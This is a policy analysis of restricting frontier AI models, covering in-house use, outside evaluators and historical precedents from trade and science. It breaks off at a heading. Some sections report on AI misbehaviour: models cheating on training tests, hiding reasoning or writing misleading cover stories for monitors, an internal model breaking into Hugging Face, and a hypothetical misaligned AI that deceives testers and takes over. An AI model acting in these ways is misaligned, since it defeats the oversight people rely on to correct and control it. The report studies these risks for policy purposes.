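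The first letter made no exception for defenders. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws lost access for two weeks. The loss came ten days after an executive order had told agencies to help hospitals, banks and utilities get such tools. The damage was probably small because Anthropic's other models stayed available, but a ban lasting months would have harmed defenders far more. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer, because the exemption of 26 June covered only American organisations. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that attackers should be assumed to have frontier models or slightly older ones already, while defenders are "bound by policy".

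The directive also did not say what conditions would end it. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can find it. The first criterion compares the bypass with its substitutes, and on Anthropic's evidence the Amazon method would score close to zero on it. However, Anthropic has an interest in low scores and is helping to write the scale.

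Under the simpler test in the abandoned 2025 rule, a control ended when an open model caught up. This would not always have favoured the developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open model known to match Mythos 5 on simulated attacks, came out on 4 November, so by that measure the government could have kept the control on Mythos 5 four months longer than it did.

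## Safety and power among those who keep access

Even the strictest restriction leaves somebody with access to the model. The developer's staff can use it, and selected customers or a government agency often can too. Vetting and export rules don't prevent accidents inside the company, and they give the people who keep access an advantage over everyone else.

### The danger of in-house use

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), argues that developers should not delay a model's public release unless they also slow its development and their own use of it. The post is mainly about the risk that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals nobody intended, seizes control of society, or that a few people do so with an AI that obeys only them.

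In both cases the decisive moment probably comes well before release. A developer uses a new model to help build a more capable one, which then helps build the next. Eventually one of these models could take over if it were released to the public. But an earlier model will have done much of the work of building it, and if that earlier model was misaligned, its successor may be too. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, to which company and government leaders soon defer. A safety check just before public release would come far too late.

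According to the post, a company's plan to spot the dangerous model in testing and never release it would probably fail. An AI that capable might behave well whenever people tested it, or win the political argument over its own release. Competition would push the company to release it anyway, and somebody could steal the weights.

Delay also leaves outsiders with less experience with recent models. Suppose a developer finishes model A in January, B in May and C in September, using each to build the next, and C is the first dangerous model.

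| Policy | When the developer finishes C | What outsiders have used by then |
|---|---|---|
| Release every model at once | September | B for four months |
| Delay only the public release by six months | September | A for two months |
| Delay both release and in-house use by six months | September of the next year | B for four months |

Delaying only a model's release does not postpone the next model, and it means that nobody outside the developer has seen the first model when the next one arrives. This matters because outside researchers find problems that the developer missed, and governments and the public are slow to react to abilities they have only heard about. According to the post, giving a model only to a limited group of partners loses most of the benefits of public release.

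Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos in-house on 24 February 2026, 15 weeks before it released Fable 5 to the public. On METR's trend, the length of the tasks models can handle nearly doubles in that time. A 15-week delay can therefore leave the public with models that handle tasks about half as long as the company's own can.

The post also criticises laws whose requirements apply when a model is released. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a transparency report, including assessments of catastrophic risk, before they release a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from the start of 2027. The report need not take long to write, but a developer can delay publishing it by keeping the model in-house, where the danger is greater, according to the post. Making developers liable for harm could also encourage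 them to keep models in-house, because in-house use seldom harms outsiders directly, although an internal OpenAI model did break into Hugging Face's systems.

### Reasons to delay release anyway

The post accepts that withholding the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk for some weeks or months. It describes the effect over one to five years as uncertain, because gradual release shows people what models can do and lets more of them build defences. Over longer periods, it describes delay as probably harmful.

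Developers could instead keep public models permanently behind their best ones, so that defenders always had much better models than attackers. According to the post, this is possible but expensive. It would also require discipline from every developer. If one developer then released a far stronger model, society would face a sudden jump in capability with little preparation.

The post's case for early release depends on the judgment that models at the level of Mythos carried little risk of a global catastrophe. Events since then have not contradicted this. Chinese developers published the weights of comparable models in the autumn, which has so far led to more and cheaper cyberattacks but no global catastrophe. But the judgment does not apply to stronger models, especially one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

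Rivals can also use a released model to speed up their own AI research, either by having it do some of the work or by distilling it. According to the post, this is plausibly the biggest downside of release, though its guess is that the benefits are greater. The effect is smaller if rivals already have a decent substitute, as in the earlier example of a research race. A developer can reduce it further by blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

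Finally, delaying release may be a first step towards delaying development. The post calls this very possible and argues that people who support delays for this reason should say so. They have since had some encouragement. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to pace their progress, and OpenAI's chief scientist later proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the past, so months of caution about releases had evidently not slowed the company's development work.

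### What employees told Axios

The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

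Some of the employees' worries concern reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models are better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by getting round safety measures. They are also becoming harder to monitor. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it.

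An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Axios quotes, neither spokesperson confirms or denies what the employees said about the tests.

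Two dozen sources are good evidence of a serious dispute inside these companies, but much weaker evidence about the models, because Mills doesn't name the sources or the models they fear and gives no results from the tests. The description would fit a model that escaped its controls once in ten thousand attempts or one that escaped every time. Mills also doesn't give a number for "many employees".

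An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, so the gap between internal and public models is probably large. The Hugging Face break-in supports the fears about control. It happened while the model was still in-house, so withholding the model from the public could not have prevented it.

One idea under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies for good and give outsiders only products built on them, for instance in science or mathematics. This might well reduce misuse, but it would make the gap between internal and public models permanent, and employees would continue using the models that some of them consider uncontrollable.

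### Who gets the model, and what a place is worth

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (June 2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects that restrictions let a few companies and government agencies decide who benefits from AI. Anthropic picked Glasswing's partners, and the government approved OpenAI's first GPT-5.6 customers one by one.

A place on such a list can be valuable, particularly if competitors are not on it. Suppose a model would save each of ten payment companies $10 million over five months. If all ten get it on the same day, competition will eventually force them to pass most of the saving on to their customers. If only one gets it, that company can leave its prices unchanged and keep the $10 million. It would be willing to pay the developer nearly that much for its place. Instead of money, it could offer to sign a longer contract, or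 keep quiet when the developer was in a dispute with a regulator.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has granted access in return for favours. Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner when it reported the weakness in Fable's safeguards, which is some evidence against such trades.

Developers also control what kind of answer each user gets. At Fable's launch, users who asked about most restricted subjects saw a notice that an older model was answering, but those whose requests looked like distillation got the older model without notice. AI researchers protested, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. This correction happened only because the company had disclosed the practice or somebody had noticed it, and users can't count on either.

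The government's choices raise a similar problem. Some people already suspected that the government imposed the controls on Fable because of a grudge, and the Stimson Center warns that officials could use safety reviews to discipline companies that displease them.

The think tank also argues that restrictions take money and attention away from repairing software, citing the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency for 2027. That is a poor example, because the administration might have proposed the cut anyway. Glasswing also combined restricted access with repairs. The think tank's worry about precedent is more convincing. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but fears that less well-meaning companies will copy the method.

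### Checking claims about a model that outsiders can't use

Thousands of people can test a developer's claims about a released model, but claims about an internal model are much harder to check, even when the developer publishes a report. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

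The public version made a close call look settled, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed a threshold the company had set as an early warning. Nobody could have reached this view from the public report alone.

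### Letting outside evaluators in

The main remedy so far is to give independent evaluators access that the public doesn't have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions.

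METR's study of Anthropic's research speed shows what such access can achieve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main estimate is public, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

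Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that houses some of them.

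Despite these weaknesses, METR has disagreed with Anthropic. Besides its doubts about the August report, METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risks of automated research. A captured evaluator would probably have approved both reports. METR's lack of legal power is a harder objection to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic stop using a model.

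OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms for two of these agreements differ a good deal from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | Subject | Main limit on publication |
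|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | How much AI speeds up research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people for 4 months | Whether models try to subvert human control | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating | No public results on internal-only models |

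Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the Transluce team's access is not comparable to an employee's. The team will examine at least one internal-only model, but the public will read only about released ones. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That could help if the committee acts on them, but outsiders won't learn whether the findings called for action.

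Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes broader terms. Its team will study models during training and in-house use, and can explain publicly how OpenAI's limits affected the work. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

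Evaluators' access to employees is also disputed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The restriction matters because employees are often the first to know that something is wrong. People who described their fears to Axios anonymously might not repeat them to an evaluator if their employer had to be told.

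Even evaluators with full access can test too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside tests have often been run on the finished model just before release, and could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a better schedule. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models during a set period, whether or not they planned to release them. But the companies approved what METR disclosed, and any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing.

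If the sources in the Axios article are right about hidden reasoning, evaluators will also learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Apollo plans to test whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, which could show how much anyone should rely on access to that written reasoning.

### Reports, end dates and independent selection

A developer can publish a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and test results, even for a model it keeps from the public. Anthropic did this for Mythos, covering weapons, cybersecurity and the model's own behaviour. The developer can use a card to warn people about what exists, but it chooses the tests and outsiders can't repeat them. Rivals also learn what is possible. Cards would be more useful if developers had to publish them within a set time of first using a model in-house, since a rule tied to release doesn't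 cover models that are never released.

A fixed end date would stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent by default. Anthropic made the release of Mythos conditional on good enough safeguards, and decided for itself what counted as good enough. If a restriction ended after 90 days unless an outside body agreed to extend it, the developer would have to justify an extension. The safeguards might not be ready by then, so the outside body would need enough access to judge whether an extension was justified. An end date would also not limit in-house use in the meantime. The AI Futures post goes further for models that can nearly automate AI research, proposing that companies release them before using them for that research. Few companies are likely to agree, because their rivals would get the model at the same time.

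An independent body could also choose who gets early access, as Toh and Jain propose. It would have less reason than the developer to favour an investor or a large customer, and it could admit competing firms on the same day so that none gained an advantage. But it would need staff who understand both the models and the industries that want them, and many such people work for the developers or have friends who do.

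## Precedents from trade: machinery, computers, encryption and satellites

Britain banned the export of some textile machinery for almost 150 years, and a committee of Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for 45 years. The United States strictly controlled exports of encryption software in the 1990s, and from 1999 it applied its weapons export rules to commercial satellites. Governments ended or greatly loosened all four sets of controls long ago, so there is better evidence about them than about restrictions on AI models, including how long they delayed foreigners, what they cost sellers and why governments gave them up.

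### Britain's ban on exporting machines and skilled workers

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists a series of British laws on textile machinery that began in 1695. Later acts covered metalworking and the equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. Parliament also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. It wanted to stop foreigners from making the cloth that Britain sold them.

Samuel Slater got around both bans by carrying a design in his head. According to the National Park Service's *Early American Manufacturing*, he had risen from apprentice to overseer in an English factory that used Richard Arkwright's water frame, a water-powered machine for spinning cotton. Americans were offering bounties for textile technology, so in 1789 Slater posed as a farmer and sailed to New York. In December 1790 he started the first permanent American cotton-spinning mill, in Pawtucket,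 Rhode Island.

The mill's backers already had machines when Slater arrived. According to EBSCO's *Slater's Spinning Mill*, they had been experimenting for years when he inspected their works in January 1790 and told them the machinery was unworkable. He succeeded in less than a year, so they had mainly lacked his skill. Arkwright had patented the water frame in 1769, about 21 years before the United States got a lasting mill. The ban probably explains only part of that delay, since the Americans had also fought a war and had little money for factories.

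In 1824 a committee of the House of Commons reported on the emigration ban. Its resolutions, recorded in Hansard, said that many able artisans had gone abroad anyway, and that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop anyone determined to leave. Some who had left were afraid of being punished if they came home. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, the mathematician and inventor Charles Babbage (1832) wrote that officials couldn't see through the workers' disguises, so the threat of punishment did more to keep emigrants away than to prevent emigration. Parliament repealed the ban in 1824.

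The ban may have worked better in wartime. The American Economic Association (2017), describing research on the Napoleonic Wars, states that Britain mostly kept its engineers and skilled workers at home in the early nineteenth century. This is compatible with the committee's evidence, much of which concerned the years after the war, when travel was easier. And a country may need only a few people like Slater to start an industry.

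### Smuggling machines in pieces

Parliament kept the ban on exporting machinery after it had allowed skilled workers to emigrate. Hansard records a speaker in June 1825 who could not see why machines should be treated differently from mechanics but would not propose repeal while manufacturers were so alarmed.

The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, could license exceptions. Its president, William Huskisson, told the Commons in December 1826 that he allowed exports of bulky machines that contained a lot of raw material, and refused modern ones whose value lay mainly in their design (Hansard, 1826). But customs officers had already testified that they found it very hard to tell permitted machines from prohibited ones (Hansard, 1825).

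Exporters also took machines apart. Hansard records that William Gladstone, the later prime minister, described the practice in August 1843 when he moved the repeal of the ban. Officers could seize a few parts, but these were worthless without the others, so the owners could buy them back for a nominal sum and export them. A customs official told Parliament in 1824 that people evaded the law in countless instances, and he still held that view when a new committee asked him in 1841. Another member of Parliament, Joseph Brotherton, assumed in the 1843 debate that smugglers exported twice as much machinery as the £500,000 worth that had passed through customs in the past year. He was guessing, but customs officers probably could not have produced a better figure.

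Charles Hindley, who represented a cotton-spinning town, replied that the government could have stopped the smuggling by making manufacturers register every machine they built. Nobody had tried this. It might have worked at large factories, where workers knew which machines were going abroad, but it would not have stopped people from smuggling drawings of the machines.

### The economists' case for repeal

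Economists disagreed about the ban. In the 1826 debate, the economist Robert Torrens said Britain should keep "with a firm hand" whatever exclusive advantages it had. Henry Warburton answered that nine tenths of British machinery was already open to all Europe and that encyclopaedias printed drawings of it. Robert Peel, then home secretary, pointed out that machines had improved since an 1821 encyclopaedia described them.

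Babbage thought these constant improvements were a reason to allow exports. He imagined a manufacturer in a rich country who installs a better machine. A rival in a poorer country notices only when prices fall, then has to find out how the machine works and build a copy, slowly and at greater cost. If this takes two or three years, the first manufacturer will have recovered much of the expense by then and can afford to cut prices again.

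Babbage did not expect exports to destroy this lead. Machine makers would offer a new machine first to the nearby customers they knew, and they already charged foreigners 5 to 25% more. Foreign orders would also support more skilled machine makers in Britain, whose next improvements would reach British factories first. This argument depends on Britain continuing to improve its machines before anyone else does. Babbage quotes witnesses before an earlier parliamentary committee who expected British superiority to last "for ages". By 1900 the United States and Germany had overtaken Britain in several major industries, though this doesn't show that machine exports were the cause.

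In 1843 Gladstone estimated how much the ban on machinery exports still raised foreign manufacturers' costs. Foreign machine makers charged 20 to 30% more than British ones. If foreigners could buy British machines legally, they would still pay about 10% for transport and 10 to 15% in import duty, so by his reckoning they would save only 5 to 10%. Opponents of exports had themselves put the cost of machinery at no more than 5% of the value of the goods it made. The ban therefore raised the cost of foreign cloth by 0.25 to 0.5%.

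The ban had been worth more when few foreigners could build good machines. Gladstone said that foreigners who depended on smugglers used to pay 50% more for machines than British manufacturers did. By the same method, that extra cost comes to 2.5% of the value of the cloth. Even this figure leaves out people such as the Pawtucket partners, who couldn't get a working machine at any price.

The ban cost British machine makers more as substitutes appeared. Belgium's machinery exports grew from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although speculation was unusually high that year and the average over the latest five years was £146,000. A buyer told Gladstone that he had sent his Sardinian orders to Belgium because of the ban. Joseph Hume, who had campaigned for repeal since the 1820s, knew of a British firm that lost a £100,000 order because it could not be sure of getting a licence in time.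 The ban also weakened Britain's position in trade talks. Henry Labouchere, a former minister, recalled a French negotiator saying how hard it was to persuade the French that Britain wanted fair terms while it kept the ban.

Some of the lost business came back when Britain loosened the rules. British machine makers told Gladstone that Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery once Britain allowed exports of it, and Belgian makers complained that British competitors were displacing them. The British makers had an obvious interest in making this case, but the Belgians had no reason to exaggerate the benefits of British free trade. Parliament repealed the restrictions in 1843.

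### CoCom and the Soviet Union

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno describe its history in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. CoCom eventually had seventeen members, including Japan and most of NATO, though it was not based on a treaty. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted technologies, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery.

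A member could ask for an exception if an item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use. When tensions eased in the 1970s, exceptions rose to thousands a year. One let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them build more accurate missiles.

The lists were hard to keep short. A 1976 report for the US Defense Department argued that the know-how behind a product mattered more than the product, and that even civilian computers should be controlled because they would accustom Soviet society to advanced technology. In the 1980s the department insisted on controlling personal computers that, as The Economist wrote, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places".

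The Soviet Union got much of the technology it wanted despite Western export controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were trying to steal foreign technology, about sixty of them from a consulate near Silicon Valley. A senior CIA official estimated in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the country had acquired.

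Estimates of the resulting delay vary widely. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. But in 1978 the official who ran the department's export controls estimated the lead in electronics at about two to five years, and he thought the controls contributed to it. Either the two estimates were of different things or at least one was badly wrong.

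Lind and Mastanduno think that the Soviet economy held back its own technology more than CoCom did. Managers had to meet quotas, which a new process put at risk. In one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers change the instruction "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Copying also kept the Soviets behind in computing. Their Ryad computers of the 1970s copied the design of IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and by the time they were in production IBM was selling its successor. CoCom may have slowed such copying, but lifting the controls would not have made factory managers more willing to adopt new processes.

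In the best-known violation, which came to light in 1987, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, which made submarines much harder for NATO to track. Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests at first, but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. It behaved much like developer A in the earlier example, which withholds its model only as long as it expects developer B to do the same.

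The embargo cost the members little money, because trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10% of their trade. It did more harm to relations between them. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the order. American firms also lost business to European and Japanese competitors whenever American rules were stricter than everyone else's.

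CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Its much looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has a common list of controlled goods and technologies but lets each of its 42 members, including Russia, decide what to export.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the United States classified strong encryption as a munition because it feared that adversaries would use it to communicate securely.

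The control was already failing in 1991, when the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies spread abroad over the internet almost immediately. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published the source code as a book. The controls did not apply to printed books, so anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the software. The State Department likewise allowed exports of a textbook by Bruce Schneier but not of a disk containing the code printed in the book.

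Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court after the government told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the Constitution, and an appeals court panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then decided to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before it could do so.

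American companies had to sell weaker encryption abroad. Netscape's international web browser used 40-bit keys, while the American version used 128-bit keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try, so the American version had 2^88 times as many. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the international version in eight days, using computers at French research institutes. Foreign companies could sell full-strength encryption to customers American firms weren't allowed to supply, and this cost American firms more as online shopping and banking grew.

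In January 2000 the United States let companies export most commercial encryption after a single review, and let programmers publish source code online if they notified the government. The earlier controls, which limited exports to weak encryption so that foreigners would be less secure, still left Americans exposed years later. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers, including American ones, into using old export-strength keys that nobody had removed.

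### Satellites after 1999

American satellite companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches in the 1990s, and Congress feared that this had taught the Chinese how to build better missiles. From 1999 it therefore put commercial satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. A foreign satellite with even one controlled American component needed American permission to launch on a Chinese rocket.

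European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, sold satellites it called ITAR-free. China began launching some of them in 2005, after waiting roughly six years for a substitute. These satellites were not entirely free of American technology. In 2013 the American parts maker Aeroflex settled charges over unlicensed exports of controlled electronics, some of which had gone into them.

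Lind and Mastanduno report that the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005, and attribute the fall to the controls. In a market of constant size, that would mean losing about 35% of sales. The controls probably did not cause all of it, because the market for communications satellites collapsed after the telecoms boom ended in 2000, and European manufacturers might have become more competitive anyway. The size of the fall also depends on the starting year and on whether the count includes satellites bought by the US government, a customer few foreign companies could hope to sell to. The redesigned European satellites are better evidence that some customers left because of the rules.

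In 2013 Congress gave the president power to relax the controls, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's more flexible system. The ban on exports to China stayed. Congress had evidently concluded that it could keep satellites from China while making them easier to sell to other countries, such as France.

### How AI models compare

Four features explain much of the difference between these cases.

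| | How easily others can copy it | Who can supply it | Agreement among supplying countries | Skill or equipment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery | Slowly, until enough machines and workers had left | Britain, later also Belgium and others | None | Skilled builders and operators |
| CoCom goods | Slowly, even with stolen designs | Western countries and Japan | Common lists, uneven enforcement | Advanced factories and experienced engineers |
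| Encryption | Almost free | Any competent programmer | Weak | An ordinary computer |
| Satellites | Slowly | Mainly American and European firms | None on the American rules | Specialised factories and engineers |
| Hosted AI models | Partly, through distillation | A few developers, mostly American and Chinese | None between those two countries | Almost none to use, but a great deal to build |
| Open weights | Almost free | Mainly Chinese developers at the frontier | None | Dozens of advanced chips for the largest models |

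Woodward and Rogoyski point out that open weights are most like encryption, because copying them costs almost nothing. But the largest open-weights models need expensive hardware, while an encryption program runs on any computer. Open weights also become outdated faster than encryption software. A copy of PGP downloaded in 1991 could protect messages for years, but the best open weights of 2025 are already well behind the frontier. Controlling the next release therefore has some value even after the last one has spread, though it had little for encryption.

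Hosted models avoid the main weakness of the machinery ban, since no machine has to cross a border. The nearest equivalent to exporting a machine in pieces is distillation, which means training a new model on the hosted model's answers. A single answer, like a single part, is of little use to the copier. But distillation produces only an imperfect copy, whereas the smuggler ended up with the original machine.

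Britain also kept selling its cloth while it withheld the machines. An embargo on a hosted model withholds the equivalent of the cloth, because foreign customers lose the service. The closer precedent is France, where Napoleon's blockade shut out British goods. According to research described by the American Economic Association, the French cotton industry, especially in the north, became competitive during the blockade, and its exports kept growing afterwards. American embargoes could shelter Chinese AI developers in the same way, though China already has many strong developers and so needs the shelter less than the French cotton industry did.

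CoCom's members controlled nearly all the advanced technology that the Soviet Union wanted, so in principle they could have agreed to cut off every legal source. An agreement among American allies cannot do that for AI, because the main alternative supplier is China, the country that the United States most wants to restrict. Chinese companies are also much better than Soviet factories were at using the technology they obtain. The years of delay attributed to CoCom are therefore a poor guide to what an embargo on models could achieve. The controls on advanced chips resemble CoCom more closely, because the scarce equipment comes from a handful of allied countries.

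The closest precedent for switching off a hosted model may be satellite navigation. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe then funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, together spending tens of billions of dollars. They had reasons besides the fear of losing GPS, since armed forces want their own navigation and governments like to support their space industries. Still, Europe paid for a duplicate despite having been allied with Washington for decades. A government that loses access to a frontier model has a harder choice, because a national model would need replacing within months, whereas a navigation system stays useful for years.

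Skilled people matter as much in AI as they did in cotton. Even if a developer keeps its weights secure, an engineer who knows how to train the next model can take a job in another country. Nobody has proposed forbidding AI researchers to emigrate, but many of those working in the United States are foreigners who can go home, and others may decide not to come. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The June 2026 directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If such orders became common, they could drive away the people who know most about building these models, much as the British emigration law kept skilled workers from coming home.

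## Precedents from science: fission, cryptography and bird flu

Scientific results are harder to control than machines because they can leave a country in a letter or in someone's memory, and other scientists can discover them independently. Scientists and governments have still tried several times since the 1930s to keep dangerous results out of print, and a few of these attempts worked.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether attackers would get a result even if nobody published it, and whether they could use it. Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders, and also whether a good defence exists and how hard it would be to spread.

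Whether publishing a discovery helps attackers more than defenders varies by field. A software company can often send everyone a patch within weeks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. A design for a uranium centrifuge is of no use to someone building a bomb shelter, so it helps attackers much more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to favor defenders less in AI than in software, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, that nobody can patch.

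They also reject the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is good advice when the field can agree on a rule, but a scientist who can't hold the others to one still has to guess what they will do, as a group of physicists discovered in 1939.

### Szilard's appeal for silence

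In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee there, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, the process could sustain itself and perhaps power an enormously destructive bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a strong group in Paris. Their letters show that Szilard asked for very little at first. He explained that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results on this subject, and promised to cable if they decided anything.

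No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that the splitting releases neutrons. The historian Spencer Weart describes what followed in *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard's colleagues at Columbia University had found the same thing and agreed to delay their papers, although the most eminent of them, Enrico Fermi, disliked secrecy. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a competing group in Washington promised to join.

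Joliot-Curie first replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless side effect. Joliot-Curie then cabled that he wanted to publish. He believed in open science, and his group thought nuclear power stations were much closer than bombs. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If someone broke it, they might lose credit and funding to that group. He later wrote to Szilard that an agreement could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

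Joliot-Curie faced the same problem as developer A in the earlier example. Szilard's plan protected scientists' claims to be first but offered them nothing for their lost publications. He later suggested paying young physicists who held papers back.

On 22 April 1939 the journal *Nature* printed the French estimate that each uranium nucleus releases three to four neutrons when it splits (the true figure is about 2.5). A British physicist warned his government and German physicists wrote to two ministries, which led to official research in both countries. Withholding the estimate would probably have delayed these programmes rather than prevented them. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was already common knowledge in 1939 that a nuclear bomb had come closer.

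### The physicists' own censorship

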